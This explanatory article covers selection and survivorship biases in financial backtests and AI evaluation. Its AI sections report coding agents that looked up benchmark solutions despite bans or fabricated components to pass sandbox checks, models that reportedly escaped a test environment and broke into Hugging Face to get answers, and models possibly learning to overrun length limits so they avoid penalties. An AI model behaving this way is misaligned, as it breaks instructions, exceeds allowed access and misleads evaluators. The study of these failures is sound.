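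NIST judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, and leaves open whether the model knew or should have known that it was breaking a rule. That test is enough to decide whether a score is valid, but not whether the agent disobeyed anyone. In the experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, the standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade lookups. With that prompt and internet access, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to find or recall the existing solution in 84.7% of runs. When the prompt forbade this, the rate fell to 9.8%. Much of the behavior looks like an agent doing what its instructions didn't rule out, although the three models still tried in 9% to 14% of runs when the prompt explicitly banned it.

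Blocking the internet without changing the prompt lowered the rate for GLM-5.3-Flash only to 83.3%. Attempts succeeded less often with the block, but the agent kept trying. Dan and colleagues saw a related problem when agents could not download a component that a project needed. Some agents fabricated the component, and their work passed in their own sandbox but failed when the harness applied only their code changes to a clean copy of the project.

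### Research agents that find the answer key

Some agents must search the web to do their task, so an evaluator can't simply disconnect them. Search-time contamination occurs when such an agent finds the test question or its answer online during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions, many of which come from licensing exams and appear on study websites.

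They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found an answer, it usually dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Turning on web search raised its accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%, but the gain reflects both copied answers and useful research.

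Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4 points. The 4-point figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for AI systems. The agent got 24.8% of them right, but only 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches showed no sign of contamination. The evidence is weak because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149.

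Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, which are based on the US medical licensing exam. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without, so finding the answers could have added only about two points. Like Opus 4.8, it often found answers to questions it could have solved anyway.

Restricting searches to trusted sources helps prevent leakage only if the test questions don't come from those sources. Valyu's agent, which appeared to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the 100 MedQA answers. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

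OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were being evaluated on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, and broke in to obtain the solutions.

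## Survivorship bias: the missing Nasdaq delistings

Survivorship bias comes from missing information, whereas AlphaSector's backtest and the coding agents had access to information they should not have had. A database of share prices may leave out failed companies. Or it may include them up to their last day on the exchange but omit what shareholders lost afterward.

Those later losses follow a delisting, when an exchange stops trading a company's shares. The owners keep their shares and may be able to sell them through dealers outside the exchange, in the over-the-counter market, or may get a payment when the company closes down. The delisting return is the percentage change from the last price on the exchange to what they receive. *Information on the preprocessed CRSP data set* (Hillert, 2025) gives the example of a share that last traded at $10 and paid out $4, a delisting return of −60%.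 The return can also be positive, because a company that buys another often pays more than the market price. If the delisting return is missing, a backtest may treat the $10 as the investor's final value.

### Why a search would buy failing companies

Suppose a strategy puts equal amounts into 100 stocks whose prices have collapsed. Over the next year, 50 of them go to zero and the other 50 gain 60%. The return is

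(50 × (−100%) + 50 × 60%) / 100 = −20%

A database that includes only surviving companies omits the 50 failures, so a backtest shows a gain of 60%. If 90 of the stocks had gone to zero and 10 had gained 60%, the true return would be −84%, but the backtest would still show 60% because it leaves out the risk of failure that makes the strategy bad.

If a search compares this strategy with one that earns 8% by buying sound companies, none of which fail, it picks the collapsed stocks. In the earlier notation, the simulator's recurring error bᵢ is 80 percentage points for the collapsed stocks and zero for the sound companies. The error changes the ranking because it is largest for strategies that buy the most failures, whereas an equal error for every strategy would leave the ranking unchanged.

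A milder form of survivorship bias affects any comparison of risky and safe investments. Among funds that take large risks, the big losers close and the big winners stay in the data. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that this can make past performance appear to predict future performance. In some of the paper's numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to account for the published evidence of such predictability.

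### Nasdaq's missing losses

The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) maintains one of the most widely used databases of US share prices. *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (Shumway, 1997) found that the database lacked correct delisting returns for most of the stocks delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy or other negative reasons. Over-the-counter prices showed that the omitted losses were large. The paper also found that these delistings generally surprised investors. If investors had expected them, prices would have fallen beforehand, and the database would already have contained most of the loss.

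*The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* (Shumway and Warther, 1999) later found that the missing returns on Nasdaq were also large and negative on average. It estimated that filling in −55% for each missing return after a performance-related delisting would correct the bias. The shares also became much harder to trade once they left the exchange.

Such losses add up quickly in a portfolio of small companies. If one in 200 of the smallest stocks delists each month because of poor performance, leaving out a −55% return each time overstates the group's return by 0.275 percentage points a month, or more than 3 points a year. Large companies seldom delist for this reason, so the same omission hardly changes their measured returns.

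The correction bears on the "size effect," the finding that shares in small companies earn more than shares in large ones. Rolf Banz reported it in 1981, and many investors came to treat it as a reliable source of profit. Shumway and Warther sorted Nasdaq stocks into 20 groups by size and compared their monthly returns before and after the correction. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Busting the Myth About Size* (2014), a commentary by the asset manager Research Affiliates, the correction affected the smallest stocks by far the most, and their extra return was no longer statistically significant. Shumway and Warther concluded that there was no evidence of a size effect on Nasdaq at any time. A search for the best size group in the uncorrected data would have favored the group with the most missing losses.

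The result covers one exchange, and researchers disagree about the rest of the market. *Size effect, book-to-market effect, and survival* (Wang, 2000) attributed most of the size effect between 1976 and 1995 to the loss of failed companies from the data. *Do Data Biases Cause the Small Stock Premium?* (King, 2003) argued that delisting bias does not account for the premium. Chance may also have contributed. The Research Affiliates commentary put the US premium at 3.4% a year from 1926 to 2014, without correcting for delistings. Removing four extreme months in the 1930s reduced it to 1.9%.

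Leaving delisted companies out of a backtest can understate a strategy's returns as well as overstate them. Strategies that sell short, or bet that a share will fall, gain when a company collapses. Beaver, McNichols and Price (2007), in *Delisting returns and their effect on accounting-based market anomalies*, found that including delisted companies raised the returns of strategies based on earnings or cash flows but lowered those of a strategy based on accruals, the part of profit that a company has not yet received in cash. Delisted companies cluster in the lowest tenth on each of these measures, and the earnings strategy bets against that group while the accruals strategy buys it.

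Researchers still use Shumway and Warther's estimate. Hillert prepares a version of the CRSP data that fills in −55% for Nasdaq and −30% for the New York and American exchanges wherever the actual delisting return is missing. This removes the bias on average, but a Nasdaq stock that became worthless still appears with a loss of 55%, so a search could still gain by favoring the worst of the delisted companies.

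A backtest also must not exclude stocks because they later failed. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) keeps each stock until its actual delisting date and includes the delisting return. The remaining money then earns the risk-free rate until the next yearly selection.

### Funds that closed

Mutual funds that do badly tend to close or merge into other funds, and many databases then drop their records. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated the effect by tracking all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received. In 1996 they estimated that looking only at survivors overstates performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

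CRSP later sold a fund database under the name "Survivor Bias Free". It listed every fund but was missing some of their returns. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) checked 342 stock funds and found that 61 lacked complete monthly returns, 59 of which had merged or closed. It estimated that using the monthly data would overstate average performance by about 0.36 percentage points a year. The estimate assumes that small funds did as well as larger ones with the same fate, since no source had monthly returns for many of the small ones.

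More years of data make this bias worse. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) found that it grew from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Funds usually close after several bad years, so many that did badly in the last year or two are still in the data, while those that did badly earlier are gone. If funds closed after a single bad year, every year of data would lose its worst results equally, and sample length would not matter.

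### Driving data without crashes

A self-driving car can plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Most recorded driving ends safely, so a world model's training data may contain few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested such models on videos of real collisions. Each model received the current scene and the path the car went on to take, but not how other road users would move. Half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the collision in 9% and 12% of scenes. The study's own model predicted it in 86%.

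Every video in this test ended in a collision, so the test measures missed crashes but not false alarms, and a model that always predicted a collision would have scored 100%. Still, missing about nine crashes in ten is a serious flaw in a planning tool. If the model predicts a safe ending for both a dangerous path and a cautious one, a planner has no reason to avoid the dangerous path, and may prefer it if it is faster. This is the closest parallel to the collapsed stocks, because a search can benefit from the missing failures without causing them. The collision figures show that the models miss crashes, but not that a planner has chosen a crash as a result.

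### Answers that run out of space

An AI system may also be able to cause its own answers to be excluded from training. When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they limit the length of each answer and cut off anything longer. They usually penalize a cut-off answer, even if it was heading toward a correct result. *DAPO* (2025) found that such penalties can disrupt training and tested overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off answers out of the training update.

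A wrong answer that fits within the length limit makes similar answers less likely, but a cut-off answer has no such effect because it is filtered out. If a model would probably get a question wrong, running out of space is therefore the better result.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this incentive. Its developers separated two quantities that together determine a model's accuracy:

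overall accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers

They tried several ways of filtering, hoping the model would reason better within the limit instead of just writing less. With one method, the share of cut-off answers rose during training while accuracy among finished answers kept improving. Accuracy among finished answers can rise even when overall accuracy falls. If a model finishes 90 of 100 answers and gets 63 right, its accuracy among finished answers is 70%. If it later finishes only 70 and gets 56 right, that figure rises to 80%, but overall accuracy falls from 63% to 56%.

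*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a related pattern in coding models. The more cut-off answers the developers filtered out, the faster answers grew toward the length limit. When they filtered out all cut-off answers, performance rose quickly and then declined. Training was more stable when they filtered out only those that were neither wrong nor repetitive, so the rest were still penalized.

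This suggests exploitation but doesn't prove it. Answers may have grown longer because nothing kept them short, not because the model learned to overrun on questions it would get wrong. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the extra cut-offs fell mainly on such questions.

Filtering also has a legitimate use. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped when the length limit was short, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and hurt at 32,000. This is probably because a short limit cuts off many answers that would have been correct, while a long one mostly cuts off answers that would have failed anyway. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project in which filtering discarded so many long but useful attempts that the model stopped improving.

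### Dropped runs and filtered tasks

The same problem can arise when evaluators report scores. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 45, fails 35, and crashes or runs out of time on the other 20. Its score is 45% if the evaluators count those 20 as failures and 56% if they drop them. Dropping them is fair if a faulty server stopped runs at random, but it inflates the score if the agent ran out of time because the tasks were hard.

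The agent gains nothing from the omission if the evaluators only publish the score, but it does if developers use the score to choose among many versions of the agent. A version that solves 40 tasks, fails 10 and crashes on 50 would score 80% on its completed runs and be chosen over a version that solves more tasks but scores lower. Counting timeouts as failures and repeating runs that a server fault interrupted would remove most of this advantage.

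Evaluators can also bias a comparison before any run begins by choosing tasks based on what an earlier model could solve. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated. To make the test harder, its builders remove every question A got right. If both models repeat their earlier answers, A scores zero and B scores about 50%, although they are equally good. If the builders instead keep only the questions A got right, perhaps to ensure each is solvable, A scores 100% and B about 50%. Neither model can exploit a choice made before the run, so the bias affects only the reported comparison.

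### Training only on successes

Developers often train agents to imitate recordings of earlier attempts, usually keeping only the successful ones. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes this practice as routine and points out how much it discards. GPT-4o, an older model, completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks on WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, so this filter would remove at least four in five of its attempts. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through text commands, warns that the discarded attempts often contain the lessons an agent needs for recovering from mistakes, such as how to deal with a failed installation.

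*Terminal-World* (2026) found that agents did worse after training without the failed attempts, but many of those attempts may not have been failures. The paper had four language models review 300 of them, and by majority verdict about 68% had completed the task. Part of the benefit of keeping "failures" may therefore come from keeping successes that the automatic check had rejected. The four reviewers mostly agreed with one another, but they could share the same mistakes.

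Learning from real failures can hurt an agent's performance. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) gave an agent a memory of lessons from its past attempts. The agent did somewhat better when the lessons came only from successes, possibly because failed attempts suggested misleading actions. In *RMSWeb* (2026), the agent first imitates successful runs, then practices the steps where successful and failed runs of the same task diverged.

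A world model has a greater need for examples of failure because it must predict the result of any action, including a bad one. For this reason, *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) kept the failed attempts among roughly 4,000 recordings of agents using websites and doing simulated science experiments.

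## Selection bias: the best of many trading rules

Traders keep using the rules that have done well and forget the others, so a textbook on trading contains the rules that won out over decades of informal trials. A researcher who tests the textbook rules on those same decades will find that they did well, even if only by luck.

In 1992 William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron tested 26 popular rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, from 1897 to 1986. All 26 did better than holding cash. They had not searched for good rules themselves, but they could not correct for other people's searches. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1998), Sullivan, Timmermann and White tried to reconstruct the pool of rules from which traders could have picked those 26.

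The pool had 7,846 rules, all of types that traders had used for much of the century. The simplest moving-average rule is to buy when the index closes above its average for the last few days and to bet on a fall when it closes below. Changing the number of days and adding conditions, such as a minimum gap between the index and its average, gave 2,049 versions. Other rules are based on new highs and lows, reversals of a set size or trading volume.

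### White's Reality Check

To judge the best of these rules, one has to know how well the best of 7,846 rules would have done if none of them had any skill. Many of the rules make nearly the same trades, so there is no simple formula for this. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, solved the problem by simulation:

1. For each rule, compute the average daily return minus that of a benchmark, such as holding cash. Note the highest of these averages.
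2. Build an artificial record of the same length by drawing days at random from the real one. Draw them in short runs, so that patterns from one day to the next survive.
3. Average each rule's recorded returns over the redrawn days, and subtract the rule's real average. This imitates a world in which no rule has an edge but similar rules still do well and badly together.
4. Note the highest of these adjusted averages.
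5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and count how often the artificial winner does at least as well as the real one.

In symbols, let n be the number of days, f̄ₖ the real average of rule k and f̄ₖ* its average on the redrawn days. The method compares

V = maxₖ √n f̄ₖ  with  V* = maxₖ √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ)

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which V* is at least V. It is the probability of finding a winner at least this good if no rule beats the benchmark. If 25 of 500 artificial winners match or beat the real one, the p-value is 0.05.

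White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall the next day. He built 3,654 models, each using three of 29 indicators, and scored them on 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model got the direction right 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it were the only model. The Reality Check, which accounts for the other models tried, gave 0.20, meaning the best of the 3,654 would do this well about one time in five even if none of them were better than the benchmark.

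A commentary on the test, nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011), notes that very bad rules in the pool can make it harder to detect a good one. Step 3 treats a rule that steadily loses money as if its true edge were zero, so if its returns are volatile, it can still have the best return in the artificial records. The commentary recommends a revised test that Peter Hansen published in 2005, which gives very poor rules less influence.

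### A century of profits, then a decade without them

Over the full century, the rule with the highest average return used a five-day moving average. It earned 17.2% a year before trading costs, while the index rose 4.3% a year, not counting dividends. Its Reality Check p-value was below 0.002, the smallest that 500 repetitions can produce. Hindsight accounts for little of the profit, because a trader who each day followed whichever rule had earned the most so far would have made 14.9% a year.

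The 1992 study stopped at 1986, so the next ten years were fresh data. The five-day rule, the best up to 1986, earned only 2.8% a year in that period, with a p-value of 0.32. Sullivan and colleagues also searched the whole pool of rules again in the later data. They included futures on the S&P 500, contracts that let traders bet on the index in either direction at low cost.

| Market and period | Best Sharpe ratio among 7,846 rules | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
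|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1996 | 0.82 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 0.87 | below 0.002 | 0.90 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 0.66 | below 0.002 | 0.99 |

Each of the three winning rules looks highly significant when tested on its own. But for the later periods, a search through rules with no skill would find one as good at least 90% of the time.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the profits before 1987, yet they did not continue. The stock market crash of October 1987 does not explain this, since leaving out that year did not change the result. Sullivan and colleagues think the rules may have worked until cheaper, faster trading removed the opportunity.

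Flaws in the backtest may also have inflated the earlier profits. The five-day rule made 63 trades a year, so costs of 0.27% per trade would have used up its entire return, and costs early in the century were probably higher than that. The backtest also traded at the same closing price that produced the signal. With a one-day delay, the best return in the pool fell from 17.2% to 7.8%, and the best Sharpe ratio fell to 0.34, with a p-value of 0.26. The Reality Check can't detect such flaws because it assumes the recorded returns are correct.

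### The expected best of N trials

If the trials are independent, a formula can replace the simulation. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, used it to show how quickly a search produces an impressive backtest. The best of N skill-less trials lies, on average, about this many standard errors above zero:

E[maxₙ] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

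Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ ≈ 0.5772 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. For 100 trials, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the result is 0.4228 × 2.33 + 0.5772 × 2.68 = 2.53.

For a strategy with no skill, the standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y, where y is the number of years of data. With five years of data, the standard error is 0.45, so the best of 100 trials has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.53 × 0.45 ≈ 1.1 from luck alone.

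| Independent trials | Expected best, in standard errors | Annual Sharpe ratio with 5 years of data | With 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

The formula is slightly too high for small searches, since Smith and Winkler's figure for ten candidates was 1.54.

If 7,846 independent trading rules had no predictive power, the best of them would still be expected to score 3.80 standard errors above zero by luck. That equals a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over ten years of data, or 0.38 over a hundred. The best rule of 1987–1996 had a ratio of 0.87, which is less than luck would produce over ten years. The best rule of the full century had a ratio of 0.82, more than twice what luck would produce over that period. Both comparisons agree with the Reality Check.

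With five years of data, 45 trials are enough to raise the expected best ratio to 1.0. Bailey and colleagues describe a ratio of 1.0 or better as "more than likely" in this case, which slightly overstates the odds. A few very lucky searches pull the average up to 1.0, but only about 44% of searches reach it.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Deflation means raising the bar for a result according to the number of trials behind it. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built a test on this idea that also allows for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The bar is the Sharpe ratio expected from the luckiest of N skill-less trials:

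SR₀ = √V × E[maxₙ]

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then measures how far the winner lies above the bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) )

The symbols are:

- SR: the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, for example per day, not per year.
- V: the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials, also per period.
- N: the number of independent trials, which enters through E[maxₙ].
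- T: the number of returns in the winner's record.
- γ₃: the skewness of those returns, which is negative if large losses are more common than large gains.
- γ₄: their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are more common.
- Φ: the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 independent variants on five years of daily data (1,250 days), and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. With 250 trading days a year, that is 1.5/√250 = 0.095 per day. If the variants' ratios differ only by chance, √V is 1/√1,250 = 0.028 and SR₀ is 0.072. With normal returns, the deflated ratio is 0.79, below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the researcher had tried only this one strategy, SR₀ would be zero and the deflated ratio would be 0.9996.

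Skewness and kurtosis matter for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, such as selling insurance against market crashes. A record without a crash makes such a strategy look safer than it is, and the correction does not help in that case because it can use only the losses in the record.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of SR₀ would score below the observed winner. *Backtesting and Validation*, a set of course notes, describes it as a probability of genuine skill, but that probability also depends on how common good strategies are, which the formula leaves out.

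The test is also stricter than necessary in the example. The best of 100 independent variants with no skill would reach 1.5 in only about 4% of searches, so a direct calculation would pass a strategy that the deflated ratio rejects. The results differ because the formula uses the variation of a single score, and the best of 100 scores varies less than that from one search to the next.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

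Another measure tests whether the selection procedure works at all. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) estimates how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the data does worse than the typical candidate on the rest.

The calculation starts with a table of returns, with one column per trial and one row per period. The program cuts the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks and puts half of the blocks in-sample. It finds the trial with the best score on that half, then ranks that trial against the others on the remaining blocks. It repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median out-of-sample.

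Four blocks give six splits, and if the winner ranks below the median in three of them, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is 50%. The *pbo* function in the software library fynance uses 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 splits. These splits reuse the same data, so they are not independent tests.

The PBO concerns only the choice among the candidates, as *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (Sun and Lyuu, 2022) also notes. If the trials are independent and have no skill, the winner's later rank is random and the PBO is about 50%. The rank is just as random if 50 variants are all equally profitable, so a PBO of 50% does not prove that the strategies are worthless. If all 50 lose money and one always loses the least, the PBO is zero.

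A flaw that is constant throughout the backtest can even lower the PBO. A timing error like AlphaSector's raises returns in every block, so a variant that benefits from it would rank first in-sample and high out-of-sample. The deflated Sharpe ratio also fails to detect such a flaw, since a flaw that raises SR makes the strategy appear to exceed the threshold by more.

In *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) tested how well such measures identify good strategies. They work with Minerva, a company that sells a score combining the deflated ratio, the PBO and three other checks. In artificial markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without an edge 98.9% of the time. The deflated ratio alone did so 98.8% of the time, so the other checks added almost nothing to this ranking. On real market data not used to develop the score, it had no significant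 relationship with later performance. Few strategies in that test seemed to have any edge, so there was little for the score to detect.

### Correlated trials and trials nobody recorded

The formula for SR₀ needs the number of independent trials, but most trials in a search resemble one another. The random-price experiment of Bailey and colleagues shows how much this resemblance can matter. Over ten years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio from 55,000 independent trials would be about 1.35. The Sharpe ratios of their winning rules centered on 0.9, which is what roughly 250 independent trials would give. The comparison is rough because only half of their runs used 55,000 combinations.

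The standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the winner's p-value by the number of trials, is therefore too strict when trials overlap. Researchers instead estimate an effective number of trials, for example by grouping strategies whose returns move together and counting the groups. The count depends on the similarity threshold chosen for grouping. The Reality Check and the PBO don't need this threshold because they work directly with the returns of every trial.

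All of these methods fail if some trials are missing. Bailey and colleagues give the example of an adviser who writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser repeats this with only the people whose last forecast was correct. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row. Nobody could detect the trick from those ten people's letters alone, because it depends on the letters sent to everyone else.

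A researcher who tries 1,000 variants on five years of data but reports only ten sets the bar at a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 when it should be 1.46. Even a rough count, if honest, is far better than none, because the bar rises slowly in large searches. Going from 1,000 trials to a million raises it only from 3.26 to 4.87 standard errors. *Machine Learning*, a research page from the asset manager AQR, calls on researchers to disclose the results they discarded, and the same applies when a language model proposes and tests the strategies.

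Trials by other people are harder to count. Sullivan and colleagues had to guess which rules traders had tried over a century, and they acknowledge that a larger pool could weaken their results. Missing rules would weaken the results only if they behaved differently from the included rules and did not beat the best of them by much. A missing rule that did much better would become the new best rule and could strengthen the evidence for skill.

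To look for signs of selection bias without knowing how many rules were tried, Sun and Lyuu suggest checking whether similar settings also do well. On random prices, the Sharpe ratio of a moving-average strategy jumped up and down as they changed the number of days in its averages, and the best setting's result came from only four trades. On a series with a real pattern, good settings lay next to other good settings. But a persistent flaw that benefits a whole range of settings can also produce a smooth region of good scores.

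### From backtest to live trading

Investment banks sell products that follow a fixed trading strategy, usually with a backtest for the years before launch. A 2017 study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared backtested and live results for 215 such strategies from 17 banks. According to Alpha Architect's summary of the study, *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), the median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% after launch. Only 18 of the 215 matched or beat their backtest, and 65 had a negative ratio. Backtests also poorly predicted the performance of 888 strategies on Quantopian, an online platform for building trading strategies.

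If the banks' backtests had been unbiased and markets had stayed the same, about half of the strategies should have matched or beaten their backtested results. The live records averaged only 4.6 years, so any single shortfall could be bad luck. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation when 197 of 215 strategies fell short, although many of them probably faced the same few years of market conditions.

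The Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest ones. Selection bias would explain this, since a strategy with more adjustable settings gives its designers more variants to try. The study could not count those variants, though, and complex strategies might also be more sensitive to market changes.

Even a strategy with a real edge can become less profitable as traders compete to use it. Suppose shares of a certain kind tend to rise in January. Once traders know this, they buy in December, which pushes up the price early and leaves less profit for January. A fall in live returns may therefore mean that the backtest was lucky, that other traders found the same opportunity, or both.

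David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff partly separated the effects of luck and competition in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They took 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns and compared three periods for each: the years in the original study, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication. The effect of luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, while most competitors learn of a predictor only when the paper comes out.

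Average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that originally earned 10% a year would thus have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection, because traders who found the predictor before publication may have caused some of the drop. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by people who had read the research.

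The returns fell most for predictors that had looked best. Both luck and competition could explain this, since the highest scores tend to contain the most luck and also attract the most traders. Returns fell less for predictors that involve shares which are risky or expensive to trade, and this points more clearly to competition, because competitors have more difficulty exploiting those predictors. Bank strategies launch soon after the backtest, so there is no long period in which only luck could disappear, and the two effects can't be separated that way.

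### Do published predictors replicate?

Financial economists disagree about how many published predictors were ever real. They usually judge a predictor by its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. For a strategy's return above the risk-free rate, the t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant.

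Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that this threshold is too low. They catalogued 316 published factors (predictors, or the portfolios built on them) and allowed for unpublished attempts. They proposed a threshold of 3 for new factors and concluded that most claimed findings in the field were probably false. By the formula above, 3 is about the expected best result from 400 independent trials with no skill.

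Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 predictors in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020). They gave larger companies more weight to keep the smallest from dominating the results. With this change, 65% of the predictors fell short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and 82% fell short of a stricter threshold, a t-statistic of 2.78.

Other researchers got much higher success rates. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen found that about 82% of factors replicated in US data, and that most also worked in data from 93 countries. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann followed the original methods closely in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing* (2022). Of 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, 98% were significant again.

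Much of the disagreement arises because the teams defined replication differently. Chen and Zimmermann tested whether the published calculations were right, and a lucky result passes that test when someone repeats it on data from the same years. Hou and colleagues tested whether predictors still worked in larger companies, where investors can trade more money. A predictor can pass the first test and fail the second even if the original paper contains no errors.

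Hou and colleagues also included variables that the original papers had never found to be significant predictors, which Jensen and colleagues left out, and several versions of some other variables. Jensen and colleagues measured returns after subtracting what a factor earned merely by moving with the market, whereas Hou and colleagues did not make this adjustment.

Even with the same list of predictors, the teams would treat multiple trials differently. Harvey and colleagues count each additional trial as another chance for a lucky result. Jensen and colleagues used a statistical model that starts by assuming a factor earns nothing, then adjusts its estimate using evidence from related factors. If ten measures of how cheap a company is all predict returns, each makes the others more believable. This is reasonable when the evidence comes from different countries or periods, but weaker when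 ten similar measures all did well in the same lucky years.

The number of unpublished trials is unknown, but the published results offer some evidence. If all predictors were luck and journals published only those with t-statistics above 2, most published t-statistics would be just above 2, since luck alone produces one above 4 only about three times in 100,000 trials. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2020), Chen and Zimmermann found that the returns of 156 published predictors varied too much for luck to explain. They estimated that publication bias accounted for only about 12% of the average return. This is within McLean and Pontiff's upper limit of 26%, and would leave other causes to explain most of the decline in returns after publication.

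This is good evidence against luck as the main source of published predictors, but it does not rule out fixed flaws, which can produce very high t-statistics. It also doesn't apply to every kind of search. The 73% fall for bank strategies is in Sharpe ratios, so it isn't directly comparable with the academic figures, which measure average returns. Still, a bank can tune a product's settings until the backtest looks attractive, while many academic predictors simply sort companies by one characteristic and have fewer settings to adjust.

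## AI research agents that reuse a validation set

An AI coding agent can search for a better machine learning model much as a bank's analysts search for a better backtest. The agent edits a training script, trains a model and reads the model's score on a validation set, which is data that developers keep out of training to compare models. It keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise, then tries another. Developers call this loop autoresearch, and an agent can repeat it hundreds of times unattended.

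Each pass through the agent's loop is a trial, since the agent scores one candidate and keeps it if it scores best. The search is adaptive because the agent picks each edit after seeing earlier scores. The validation scores therefore influence which candidates exist, whereas traders' deflation formulas assume a list of candidates that does not depend on the test data.

### How reuse produces a false score

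Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate a model's score. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and used half for training and half as the holdout. Because the labels were random, no model could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by at least one standard error each time, and combined 500 of them by majority vote. The resulting model scored over 63% on both halves.

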